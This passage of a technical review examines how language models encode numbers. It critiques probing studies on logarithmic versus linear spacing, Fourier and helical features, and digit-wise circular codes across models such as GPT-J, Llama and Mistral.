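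The noun control is good evidence against a general frequency effect strong enough to produce the number line, but weaker evidence about the role of frequency among numbers. Nouns vary widely in meaning, which could hide a frequency effect that would be visible among numerals, which are much more alike. A more direct test would compare numbers whose frequencies depart from the power law, such as 99 and 100, or recent years and their less common neighbours.

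### Numbers of the same length

Another approach is to hold length constant. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) tested the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as English words, in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and order. The models included BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5. The study built on *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues), which had looked for signs of a human-like number line in the vectors of digits and number words.

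Hu and colleagues present detailed results for BERT and Qwen2.5-Math. In both, the similarity between two digits fell as the difference between them grew, and also as their ratio moved away from 1. Digit count cannot explain this, because every numeral had one digit. Digits and number words occupied separate regions of the space, but the numbers were in a similar order in both.

These results support an ordered number line more strongly than a compressed one. From 1 to 9, a straight line accounts for 91% of the variance of log n, so an equally spaced code would also show much of the ratio effect. The size effect, in which 8 and 9 are more similar than 1 and 2, is a more specific sign of compression. BERT showed it across the tasks, but Qwen2.5-Math showed it only in some, including "greater than" comparisons and sentences about the next number. In some tasks, the order may also come partly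 from the sentences, since one like "The number after two is three" already puts a neighbouring number in the context. Frequency may also matter, because small numbers are generally more common even within this range.

Scientific notation separates length from size over a wider range, because 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ have the same number of characters. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict log₂ n in seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, a single probe trained on both ordinary and scientific notation reached an R² above 0.998 on new examples, which would not be possible from length alone.

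One probe could read size from both notations even if the model encoded it in a different direction for each, because a single weighted sum can cover both directions. A probe trained only on ordinary notation reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary notation. The two codes therefore overlap only partly. The probe also read the hidden state at the numeral's last token, which in scientific notation belongs to the exponent. The exponent is the integer part of log₁₀ n, so the text at that position already contains much of the answer.

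Behavioural tests with a fixed digit count have a different weakness. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model had to choose the larger of two three-digit numerals. After 8,192 examples, its accuracy was 0.97 when one number was half the other and 0.68 when they differed by a fifteenth. The model could produce this gap by comparing approximate sizes or by comparing digits from left to right. A three-digit number and its three-digit double always have different first digits, but numbers as close as 300 and 320 often share theirs, so the model has to use the second digit.

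### Similarity as numbers and as strings

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B, so the results extend beyond the small models studied in most of the literature, although they concern answers rather than hidden states.

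They compared the ratings with two distances. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one string into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. The numerical distance was

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

with a tiny constant added to each number so that 0 has a logarithm. For positive numbers, this is almost exactly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It is 0.5 for 1 and 2 and also for 400 and 800. It levels off quickly, reaching 0.98 for 10 and 500 and 0.999 for 1 and 999. A good fit therefore shows that the ratings depend on ratios, but says little about how the models would arrange very different numbers on a logarithmic line.

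Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether context changed the balance, by writing each number inside int(), which marks an integer in programming, or str(), which marks a string of characters. The table gives the average R² across the models.

| Context | Both distances | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
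| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Adding edit distance to numerical distance raised the variance explained by about 12 percentage points when there was no label, 8 points with int() and 21 points with str(). The label evidently affected the models, but spelling still had an influence when they were told that the numbers were integers. Spelling did not account for the compression, however. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the numerical distance with the plain difference |x − y| and kept edit distance in the regression, R² fell from 0.73 to 0.57.

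They repeated the test for three of the models with numbers in base 4 and base 8, which changes how the numbers are written but not their sizes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the R² for numerical distance fell from 0.78 in base 10 to 0.34 in base 4, while the R² for edit distance rose from 0.11 to 0.37. Models are trained on far less text in base 4, so they may rely on spelling when they cannot easily work out the size. The result does not imply that they rely on spelling to the same extent in ordinary decimal notation.

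Two linear probes were trained on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the prompt, one to predict numerical distance and the other edit distance. The numerical probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.53 with numerical distance and 0.65 with edit distance. Some of this mixing is unavoidable, because numbers of very different sizes often differ in length too. The hidden state was also taken just before the model gave its rating, so it may contain a comparison of the pair that is absent from the representation of either number alone.

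How numbers are written can lead models to make plain errors. Another test gave the models a target concentration of 785 parts per million for a compound and asked them to choose the closer of two test tubes, one at 685 and the other at 791. The number 685 differs from 785 by only one digit but is much further away in value. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five digits, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

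### The jumps at 10 and 100

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* directly tests whether hidden states reflect digit count. For the integers from 4 to 20, Cacioli compared logarithmic distance with a version that added 1 whenever the two numbers were on different sides of 10. The second version fitted better at every upper layer in all six models, though the average gain in rank correlation was only 0.02–0.09. In a regression, crossing the boundary at 10 explained 5–27% of the variance beyond that explained by log distance, with the lowest average in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the highest in Phi-3.5-mini.

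The jump is clearer in the individual steps. On a logarithmic line, the step from 9 to 10 would be about 5% longer than the average of the other steps between 4 and 20. In the six models it was 42–129% longer. As a control, Cacioli placed an artificial boundary at 15. The step there was close to average, and adding a jump made the fit worse.

He also taught the models an order for 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", by listing it in the prompt. The hidden states then followed the order, but adding a jump at an arbitrary position improved the correlation by only 0.004–0.017, which is a useful baseline for the smaller effects. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gain was 0.012 for the invented words and 0.023 for the real boundary at 10, so the correlation alone is rather weak evidence of a jump at 10 in that model.

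At 100, the gain in correlation was much larger, between 0.16 and 0.48. The gains at 10 and 100 are hard to compare, though Cacioli interprets the larger one as a stronger discontinuity. Between 70 and 130, the natural logarithms differ by at most 0.62, so an added jump of 1 at the boundary puts every pair that crosses it further apart than any pair on the same side. Log distance also fitted poorly over this range, which left more room for improvement. A control boundary at 150 gave gains of only 0.01–0.04, so the discontinuity at 100 is real.

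Extra tokens cannot be the whole cause, because Llama-3 showed both jumps without using an extra token at either boundary. Its gain at 100 was 0.32, more than in Mistral, Gemma or Qwen, which all use an extra token there. Llama-3's hidden states therefore carry information about digit count even when every number is one token, so Cacioli's earlier single-token check could not have removed that information.

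## What did the studies that report "linear" encoding find?

Zhu and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a model's hidden state can recover the approximate logarithm of a number in the prompt. They trained every probe to predict log₂ n, so the result doesn't show how the model spaces numbers. Yuchi and colleagues used the same target and also recovered the logarithm of numbers written in scientific notation. Several later papers nevertheless cite Zhu and colleagues as evidence that models represent n itself on a linear scale.

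### Probes on addition problems

Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 problems of the form "What is the sum of a and b?" In each problem, a and b had the same number of digits, and there were 1,000 problems for each length from two to ten digits. They trained ridge regressions on the hidden states at each layer of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B to predict the logarithms of a, b and the model's answer.

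The predictions correlated highly with the true logarithms, and those from the intermediate layers were the most precise. Mistral did better than the Llama models on every measure, while the larger Llama did no better than the smaller one. Subtraction problems produced similar trends. But when Zhu and colleagues converted the predictions back into ordinary numbers, fewer than half were within 1% of the true value. They concluded that a linear probe cannot reconstruct the original number.

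A probe's predictions can be imprecise and still correlate highly with the true values because the numbers cover such a wide range. The table shows how a probe would perform on numbers like these if it could read only their length, or only their length and first digits. The calculation assumes that numbers of each length are spread evenly, and that the probe predicts the average logarithm of all numbers matching what it can read.

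| What the probe can read | R² for log₂ n | Readings within 1% | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit count | 0.990 | about 1% | about 58% |
| Digit count and first digit | 0.9998 | about 11% | about 4.5% |
| Digit count and first two digits | 0.999998 | over 80% | about 0.5% |

On this dataset, a probe that recovered only the digit count would have an R² of 0.99, so a high R² is weak evidence that a probe recovers anything more. The share of readings within 1% is more informative. It was under half, so the probes were less precise than a reading of the first two digits would be.

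At layer 0, the probe's predictions fall into bands by number of digits, so the probe can distinguish a five-digit number from a six-digit one but is much worse at ordering numbers of the same length.

A control test shows that the probes for a and b recover more than the numbers' lengths. Zhu and colleagues trained other probes to predict a random number with as many digits as a and b. These control probes could learn only the length of their target, and their errors were larger than those of the probes for a and b. At positions before b appeared in the prompt, the probes for b did no better than the control, as expected.

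AlQuabeh and colleagues also probed eight-digit numbers one digit at a time. At the second digit of 12345678 the target was 12, and at the third it was 123. As the number grew, fewer readings fell within 1% of the target, although the correlation and squared error stayed stable. They liken the falling accuracy to logarithmic encoding, which has finer resolution for small numbers. But 1% is a relative margin, and a logarithmic code with equal noise everywhere has the same relative error at every size, so accuracy by this measure should not fall. A simpler explanation is that there are only 90 two-digit numbers, and a probe can learn to place each of them precisely.

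### Linear and non-linear probes

Zhu and colleagues also tried multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that can fit curved relationships, as probes. These should have outperformed the linear probes if the logarithm could be recovered from the hidden states only with a nonlinear function, but they generally did not. This is reasonable evidence that a linear probe is enough to recover approximate log size. It does not help determine whether the models encode n or log n linearly, because both kinds of probe were trained to predict the logarithm.

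It also does not show that the hidden states contain no further information about the number. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* used a separate circular probe for each digit, and recovered every digit of about 92% of test numbers up to 2,000 from Mistral-7B. A non-linear probe could in principle combine such digits into a precise value. Zhu and colleagues' numbers were mostly much larger, which makes the task harder, but their training target may also have been a problem. As the table shows, learning the second digit raises R² by only about 0.0002, so a probe trained to minimise squared error in the logarithm gains little from it.

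Zhu and colleagues qualify the claim in their title. They write that the real encoding may be close to a linear projection without being identical to one, and give the computer floating-point format as an example. This format stores a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, such as 40 = 1.25 × 2⁵. The exponent is the whole-number part of log₂ n, and the gaps between the numbers it can store grow roughly in proportion to their size. The format is therefore closer to a logarithmic scale than to an equally spaced one.

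### Reading size from two notations

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether models represent the sizes of numbers written in different notations. They built 11,200 questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The numbers had two to nine digits, and one in each pair was in scientific notation. They trained a ridge regression to predict log₂ n at each layer of their seven models, and chose the best layer using separate validation data.

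At layer 31 of Mistral-7B, a single projection gave the sizes of numbers in both notations with a median relative error of 2.3%. Going by the table above, this is more accurate than an estimate from the length and first digit, but less accurate than one from the first two digits.

This precision depends heavily on the format. Probes trained on one notation reached an R² of only 0.56 or 0.34 on the other. A probe that read only the digit count or the exponent would have reached about 0.99, so these probes had mostly learned directions that do not transfer between notations. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% to overfitting to very specific prompts.

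They then repeated the experiment with numerals from scientific papers, all either decimals or in scientific notation, using 4,000 for training and 500 for the final test. For Mistral-7B, the median error rose to 19.06% and R² fell to 0.51. Many readings were probably fairly close, while others missed by large factors. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with that median, an R² of 0.51 would require a typical number to lie within a factor of about 1.4 of the average, which is implausible for numbers from scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces, in which case a single linear probe would not be enough.

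The text used to train the probe also matters. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes for periodic codes on Llama-3.2-1B. Probes trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to natural language, while probes trained on natural language worked on both. The experiment did not test logarithmic probes, but it is still a reason for caution about Zhu and colleagues' results, since all their probes were trained on templated arithmetic questions.

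### From readings to comparisons and answers

Yuchi and colleagues used their probes' predictions to compare pairs of numbers. Accuracy began to fall once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. It reached chance when the base-2 logarithm of their ratio was below 0.2, meaning the larger number was less than about 15% greater than the smaller.

This is surprisingly poor for probes that can reach a median error of 2.3%. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, probes that precise would correctly order two numbers 10% apart about 98% of the time. However, the 2.3% comes from one layer of one model and from integers, whereas the comparisons covered all seven models and used numbers with decimal places. The probe readings used in the comparisons may have been noisier, although Yuchi and colleagues treat the integer and decimal versions of the dataset as interchangeable.

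Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict directly which number was larger. For four of the seven models, it remained much more accurate on close pairs than comparing separate readings of the two numbers. Comparisons based on another probe, which predicted log₂(a/b) from the same position, were also more accurate than those based on separate readings, at every ratio. The models apparently hold some information about the relation between the numbers that the probes could not recover from each number alone.

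The models' own answers were far less accurate. The table gives the percentage correct for the classifier and for the model after seeing one example.

| Model | Classifier | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 |
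| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 |

GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%. Yuchi and colleagues could not probe these models because they had no access to the hidden states, so it is unknown whether larger models have a similar gap.

The gap between the classifier and the model is partly due to the classifier learning from 8,000 labelled questions, while the model saw one example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number.

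The prompt printed in the paper puts the correct answer first in the example, but the appendix puts it second. According to the appendix, Llama-2 switched the position it chose when the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example. With either order, Llama-2's score of about 50% is due more to copying a position from the example than to failing to compare sizes.

Fine-tuning the models on the same kind of question raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised the average to 94.8%, though Llama-3.1's accuracy fell slightly. Adding the error of the log-size probe did not help. Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the hidden states while a model was answering, so their experiments do not show whether the models use the direction the log-size probe found.

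### How "linear" came to mean equal spacing

Zhu and colleagues state in their paper's title, abstract and conclusion that models encode the value of numbers linearly. They mention that the probes' target is a logarithm only in the description of the probes, which may explain why later papers report the result so differently.

Cacioli attributes to Zhu and colleagues a preference for linear over logarithmic targets, but they never compared the two. He reconciles their result with logarithmic spacing by arguing that a smooth logarithmic curve is locally straight enough for linear probes to work. This would not hold over their range, because for numbers spread evenly within each length from two to ten digits, a straight line in log n accounts for only about 30% of the variance of n. The two don't need reconciling anyway, since a linear probe that predicts log n works on a logarithmic code over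 any range. Cacioli's own probe, which he used to choose a direction for his interventions, also predicts the logarithm.

AlQuabeh and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues for the common assumption that models represent numbers uniformly and linearly, then cite the same work in the next sentence as a challenge to that assumption. They also suggest, based on their PLS results, that linear probes may overlook uneven spacing. But their PLS analysis used the raw numbers as its target, so it cannot show what a probe for the logarithm would miss.

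*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* correctly reports the high correlation and low accuracy but omits the logarithm. It concludes that a linear representation alone cannot explain exact arithmetic, which is fair whether the probe's target is the number or its logarithm. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) cites Zhu and colleagues' finding as a reason to try linear probes on arithmetic, and reports that they performed poorly on three-digit problems. This result is also consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding, since a probe can estimate log size well without recovering an exact answer.

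Some papers correctly describe what the probes predicted. Yuchi and colleagues write that the earlier study found a linear encoding in log-space. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) also note that the probes estimated the logarithm, but later say that their own results contradict the finding of linear encoding, because a probe built from sine waves recovers exact integers more often than linear probes do. Both results can be true if a model has a direction that roughly encodes a number's logarithm and periodic features that encode its exact value.

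### Comparing raw and logarithmic targets

A direct test would be to train one linear probe to predict n and another to predict log n from the same hidden states. Comparing their R² values would not be enough, because R² depends on the scale of the target. On numbers like those in Zhu and colleagues' dataset, a probe using only the digit count could reach an R² of 0.99 for log n but at most 0.79 for n.

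Kadlčík and colleagues came closest to such a test. They used Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, and probed the input embeddings (the vectors that tokens have before the first layer). One linear probe predicted the integer n directly, and another predicted the logarithm of n + 1, which they converted back to n. They tested both on numbers left out of the probes' training, rounded the predictions to the nearest integer and counted how many were correct. A probe based on sine waves consistently did better than either.

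Exact accuracy is an unfair way to choose between a raw and a logarithmic scale, though it is a sensible measure for recovering integers. A prediction has to be within 0.5 of n to round correctly, which allows an error of 10% when n is 5 but only about 0.06% when n is 900. A logarithmic probe with the same relative error at every size would therefore get many small numbers right and nearly all large ones wrong. Since 900 of the 1,000 test numbers have three digits, its score would be low even if it described the spacing well.

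No published study appears to have compared linear and logarithmic targets on the same hidden states with an error measure that is fair to both. A suitable experiment would convert both sets of predictions to the same units and report absolute and relative errors separately for small and large numbers. It would also need a wide range of numbers, because the two targets are too similar to distinguish over a narrow one.

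## Where do periodic, helical and digit-by-digit codes appear?

A probe for log size can usually distinguish 400 from 900, but not 437 from 438. Several research groups have found the finer information in components of the hidden state whose values repeat as the number increases. They describe these components as waves, a helix or one circle per decimal digit, and the same hidden states often fit more than one of these descriptions.

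### Fourier analysis over numbers

Take one coordinate of a model's vectors and list its values x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the numbers 0 to N − 1. The discrete Fourier transform multiplies this list by waves of different periods and adds up the products:

F_k = (1/√N) · Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N)

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so it can detect a wave wherever the wave starts. F_k corresponds to the period N/k, and its squared magnitude, called the power, measures how strongly the coordinate varies at that period. Researchers usually sum the power over all coordinates.

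Suppose a coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd numbers. A wave of period 2 has the same pattern, so the product of the coordinate and the wave is positive at every number, and the sum of the products is large. At the other periods, the products cancel out. The table shows how the variance of three simple coordinates divides among selected periods for the numbers 0 to 19.

| Coordinate | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
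|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Last digit | 0% | 63% | 18% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| n itself | 61% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The last digit repeats every ten numbers. It rises steadily from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0. Reproducing this pattern takes a wave with period 10 and its harmonics, which are shorter waves with periods of 10 divided by 2, 3, 4 and 5. A peak at period 5 can therefore belong to the same feature as a peak at period 10.

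The coordinate equal to n has most of its power at the longest period, and the power declines smoothly as the period shortens (the remaining 14% lies at periods between those shown). The power of log n also declines as the period shortens, so a Fourier transform is a poor way to tell equal spacing from logarithmic spacing.

### Peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, appear to have been the first to report such peaks in pretrained language models. They mainly studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned to add pairs of numbers up to 260. Its token embeddings for numbers up to 520 had peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models had similar peaks in their embeddings, so fine-tuning does not explain the peaks.

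The four periods, 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, are all harmonics of 10. If the model gave each last digit its own unrelated direction, the power at period 3.33 would be as high as at 10, 5 and 2.5, but Zhou and colleagues do not list a peak at 3.33. A code for the remainder mod 5 produces periods 5 and 2.5, and a code for even and odd produces period 2. The embeddings therefore seem to contain more structure than ten arbitrary labels for the last digit would.

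They also applied the transform to the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. In one example, "Put together 15 and 93", the answer is 108, and the component with period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers. The component with period 520 raises the scores of a broad range of numbers around 108, though it doesn't peak exactly there. Long-period components narrow the answer to a region and short-period ones pick out a number within it, so adding the five strongest components is enough to give 108 the highest score.

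To test this division of labour, Zhou and colleagues filtered either low- or high-frequency components out of the outputs of all the attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, counting every period of 10.4 or less as high-frequency. The model's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 5.9% without the low frequencies and to 27.1% without the high frequencies. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs alone led to answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing high frequencies from attention alone led to errors of less than 6.

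GPT-J and Phi-2 had peaks at similar periods in their logits without fine-tuning, when the prompt included four worked examples. Their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For those two closed models, the errors are weaker evidence of waves than logit peaks would be, because a model that handled each written digit separately would make the same errors.

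### The helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the repeating components with a number line in one formula:

h(n) = C·B(n)

B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)]

Each column of the matrix C is the direction in which the hidden state moves as one of these nine functions changes. With only one period the curve would be an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four periods it turns around four circles at once as n increases. (One of the nine functions contributes nothing, because sin(2πn/2) is zero for every whole number.)

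They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer. They added 100 because the period-100 component was strong and people write numbers in base 10. They were sensibly wary of other long periods, since a purely linear representation of numbers also has most of its Fourier power there.

The peak at period 2 appeared in an analysis of 360 numbers but disappeared with 361. An odd count has no Fourier component at exactly period 2, but a pure wave of period 2 would still keep about 64% of its height at the nearest available period. The disappearance therefore suggests that the period-2 signal is weak in GPT-J's early hidden states, even if later layers use it.

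To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the models addition problems a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99, and recorded the hidden state at a. At each layer they used PCA to reduce the hidden states to 100 dimensions, found C by linear regression and converted the result back to the full hidden state. The models process text from left to right, so the state at a cannot depend on b. Each layer therefore has only 100 distinct states, and the PCA step loses no information.

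They fitted GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B in this way, and judged the fits mainly by patching them into the models and checking the answers. The results changed little when they fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect on the answers. These are good controls against overfitting, but patching scores don't measure how much of the hidden state's variance the helix explains.

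A helix can fit well even if a model spaces numbers logarithmically. Over the numbers 1 to 99, a straight line explains 80% of the variance of log n, and adding the helix's circle of period 100 raises this to about 94%, because one slow wave can reproduce most of the logarithm's curvature. The linear term in a helix fit is therefore not evidence that the numbers are equally spaced.

### The straight line up to 99 and the break at 100

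The first principal component is better evidence on spacing. In GPT-J, it varies almost linearly with the number from 0 to 99, so 10 lies about a tenth of the way along it. On a logarithmic scale, 10 would be halfway between 1 and 100. For numbers of up to two digits, the spacing along this component in this layer is therefore much closer to linear than to logarithmic.

Neither equal nor logarithmic spacing predicts the break at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark take it to mean that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space. The break could still be part of a compressed scale if the model spaces numbers evenly within each digit length but places longer numbers closer together. Such a scale looks logarithmic over several powers of ten, as the piecewise linear code did on Cacioli's 26 numbers. Comparing the slopes on either side of 100 would test this, although GPT-J's single-token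 numbers end at 361, less than halfway through the three-digit range.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also plotted the distance between hidden states against the difference between the numbers. Distance grew more slowly than the difference over 0 to 99, but in proportion to it over 0 to 9, which they call local linearity. However, the plot pools pairs with the same difference, such as 1 and 3 with 7 and 9, so it hides any shrinking of the steps between consecutive numbers as the numbers get larger. A purely logarithmic code for 1 to 9 would also give an almost straight line, with the average distance per unit of difference varying by only about 13%. Both a logarithm and a circle of period 100 can produce the slower growth over 0 to 99, so that growth alone doesn't distinguish between them.

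Their last test of the number line helps explain why a model would need more than a line. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components for 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers using positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and an error above 0.5 is enough to give the wrong integer.

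### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva tested a code that stores the digits separately. For each digit position they trained a probe P, a matrix with two rows, to turn the hidden state h into a point on a circle. For a digit d, the training target was

P·h ≈ (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so neighbouring digits are 36° apart. A perfect set of probes would turn the hidden state for 375 into angles of 108°, 252° and 180°, for the digits 3, 7 and 5. Dividing each angle by 36° recovers the digit.

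They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the numbers up to 2,000, trained the probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200. A number counted as correct only if the probes got every digit right. They repeated the test in other bases and averaged the results over all layers from the third onwards. The table gives the results for Llama. The last column is a rough estimate of the accuracy per digit, which assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at each position.

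| Base | Digits in the longest number | All digits right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 85% |
| 3 | 7 | 6% | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 98% |

Levy and Geva use the low scores in other bases as a baseline for the high score in base 10. This exaggerates the contrast, because small bases need more digits and a single wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. Base 10 still scores highest per digit, and of the other bases they tested between 2 and 14, only base 5 came close.

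A probe that read the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. The paper concludes that a probe can recover the digits but not the value. But the digits determine the value, so the result shows that several coarse circles together hold the value precisely enough, while no single line or circle does.

Mistral, which has a token for each digit, scored 92%, about the same as Llama, which has one token for each number up to 999. A model therefore doesn't need separate digits in its input to have a digit-wise code. Levy and Geva also report evidence that the probes work on number words, which were not in the probes' training data.

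The probes do not show whether the model stores the tens digit itself or a smooth wave of period 100. A smooth wave places the numbers from 0 to 99 around a circle, with 40 to 49 on an arc of about 32°. A probe can rotate the circle to centre this arc on the position for the digit 4. Every number in the arc is then within 16.2° of that position, and the border with the next digit is 18° away. Without noise, the probe would therefore read every tens digit correctly even if the model had no tens-digit code. With noise, a smooth wave should lead to more errors near multiples of ten, such as at 49 and 50, so the distribution of probe errors could distinguish the two.

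One result from GPT-J is weak evidence for a smooth wave rather than a tens-digit code. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers not ending in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. The points fell roughly where a continuous curve would put them, with 93 between 89 and 95. A pure tens-digit circle would put all the numbers in the nineties at one point. But the fit also included a linear term, which could have produced this order by itself.

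### Errors that scatter by digit

Levy and Geva started from models' errors. They argue that if a model added numbers on a noisy number line, its wrong answers should cluster around the right one. For a sum of 833, its most common wrong answers should be numbers like 831 or 834. Answers such as 633 or 823, which also have only one wrong digit but are further away, would be much rarer.

When Llama-3-8B computed 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and often it was not the last one. GPT-4o made similar errors when it added 20 numbers. Writing the answer one digit at a time cannot explain this pattern in Llama, because Llama produces a number below 1,000 as one token.

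In a second test, Llama had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the ones digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed. If Llama were using a noisy number line, it should have done best, not worst, on the hundreds pairs, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

Both tests provide evidence against a model that relies only on a number line, whether evenly spaced or logarithmic. They are less useful for distinguishing a digit-wise code from a helix, because a helix with an accurate period-10 circle but an imprecise linear term also produces answers that are wrong by a multiple of 10. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition problems, 46% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Errors of several hundred fit the digit-wise account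 better, because even a rough linear term should prevent most of them.

### Recovering exact numbers from sine waves

Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe that classifies a token's input embedding as one of the integers from 0 to 999 instead of predicting a quantity. The probe reduces the embedding to 100 dimensions and compares the result with a reference vector for each integer. It builds these reference vectors from fixed sine and cosine waves, using learned weights. Because the waves supply a reference vector for every integer, the probe can recognise a number such as 437 even if its embedding was absent from the training data.

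They trained the probe 20 times, leaving out a different twentieth of the numbers each time. For nearly every Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 model, it identified the left-out numbers almost perfectly. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it failed only for 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order, so the result depends on a regular relation between the embeddings and the numbers.

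The largest models had about 70 billion parameters, far more than those in most studies of number codes. Unlike the others, OLMo 2 32B showed little of the wave pattern in its embeddings, and the probe did poorly. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Either its embeddings encode numbers in some other form, or its first layers construct a better code.

This probe can succeed even if the embeddings don't consist of pure waves, because its learned weights can mix waves of many periods into other shapes. In their follow-up, Štefánik and colleagues used a stricter version in which each dimension of the reference vectors is one sine wave with its own period, height and starting point. They also tested hidden states instead of input embeddings, using numbers in ordinary text about topics such as medicine and cooking rather than isolated tokens. Across the layers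 of six models, both versions were more than 80% accurate on unseen numbers in all but two cases, and usually more than 90%.

The exceptions were mostly in the first and last layers. The code changed little in the layers between, and a probe trained on one layer of Llama-3.2-1B generally worked on the others. These results don't show whether numbers are spaced evenly or logarithmically along a size direction, because waves with long periods can approximate either spacing.

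Štefánik and colleagues call language models' number representations almost perfectly universal, partly because the same 63 Fourier frequencies were the strongest in every model they compared. They chose 63 because it was the largest number at which the models agreed completely, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of the cut-off. The models agreed less on random tokens. But even a real match between spectra is weak evidence that models encode numbers in the same way, because the same peaks appear in systems that have learned almost nothing about numbers.

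### When a peak does not give a readable remainder

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and older word vectors such as GloVe. They found the same peaks when they replaced each number's embedding with the number's frequency in the training text. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, so the frequencies rise and fall with the last digit.

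To test whether the remainder n mod T can be read from the embedding of n, they trained a linear classifier to predict it. They report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. Their Theorem 1 relates this test to the Fourier spectrum.

Sort the numbers into T classes by remainder, and let μᵣ be the average embedding of class r and μ the average of all the embeddings. Let Φ_T be the total power at period T and its harmonics. The proof begins with the identity

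(1/T) · Σ ‖μᵣ − μ‖² = Φ_T / N

The left side is the variance between the class averages. The identity holds because a wave of period T has the same value for every member of a class, so the transform at that period depends only on the class averages.
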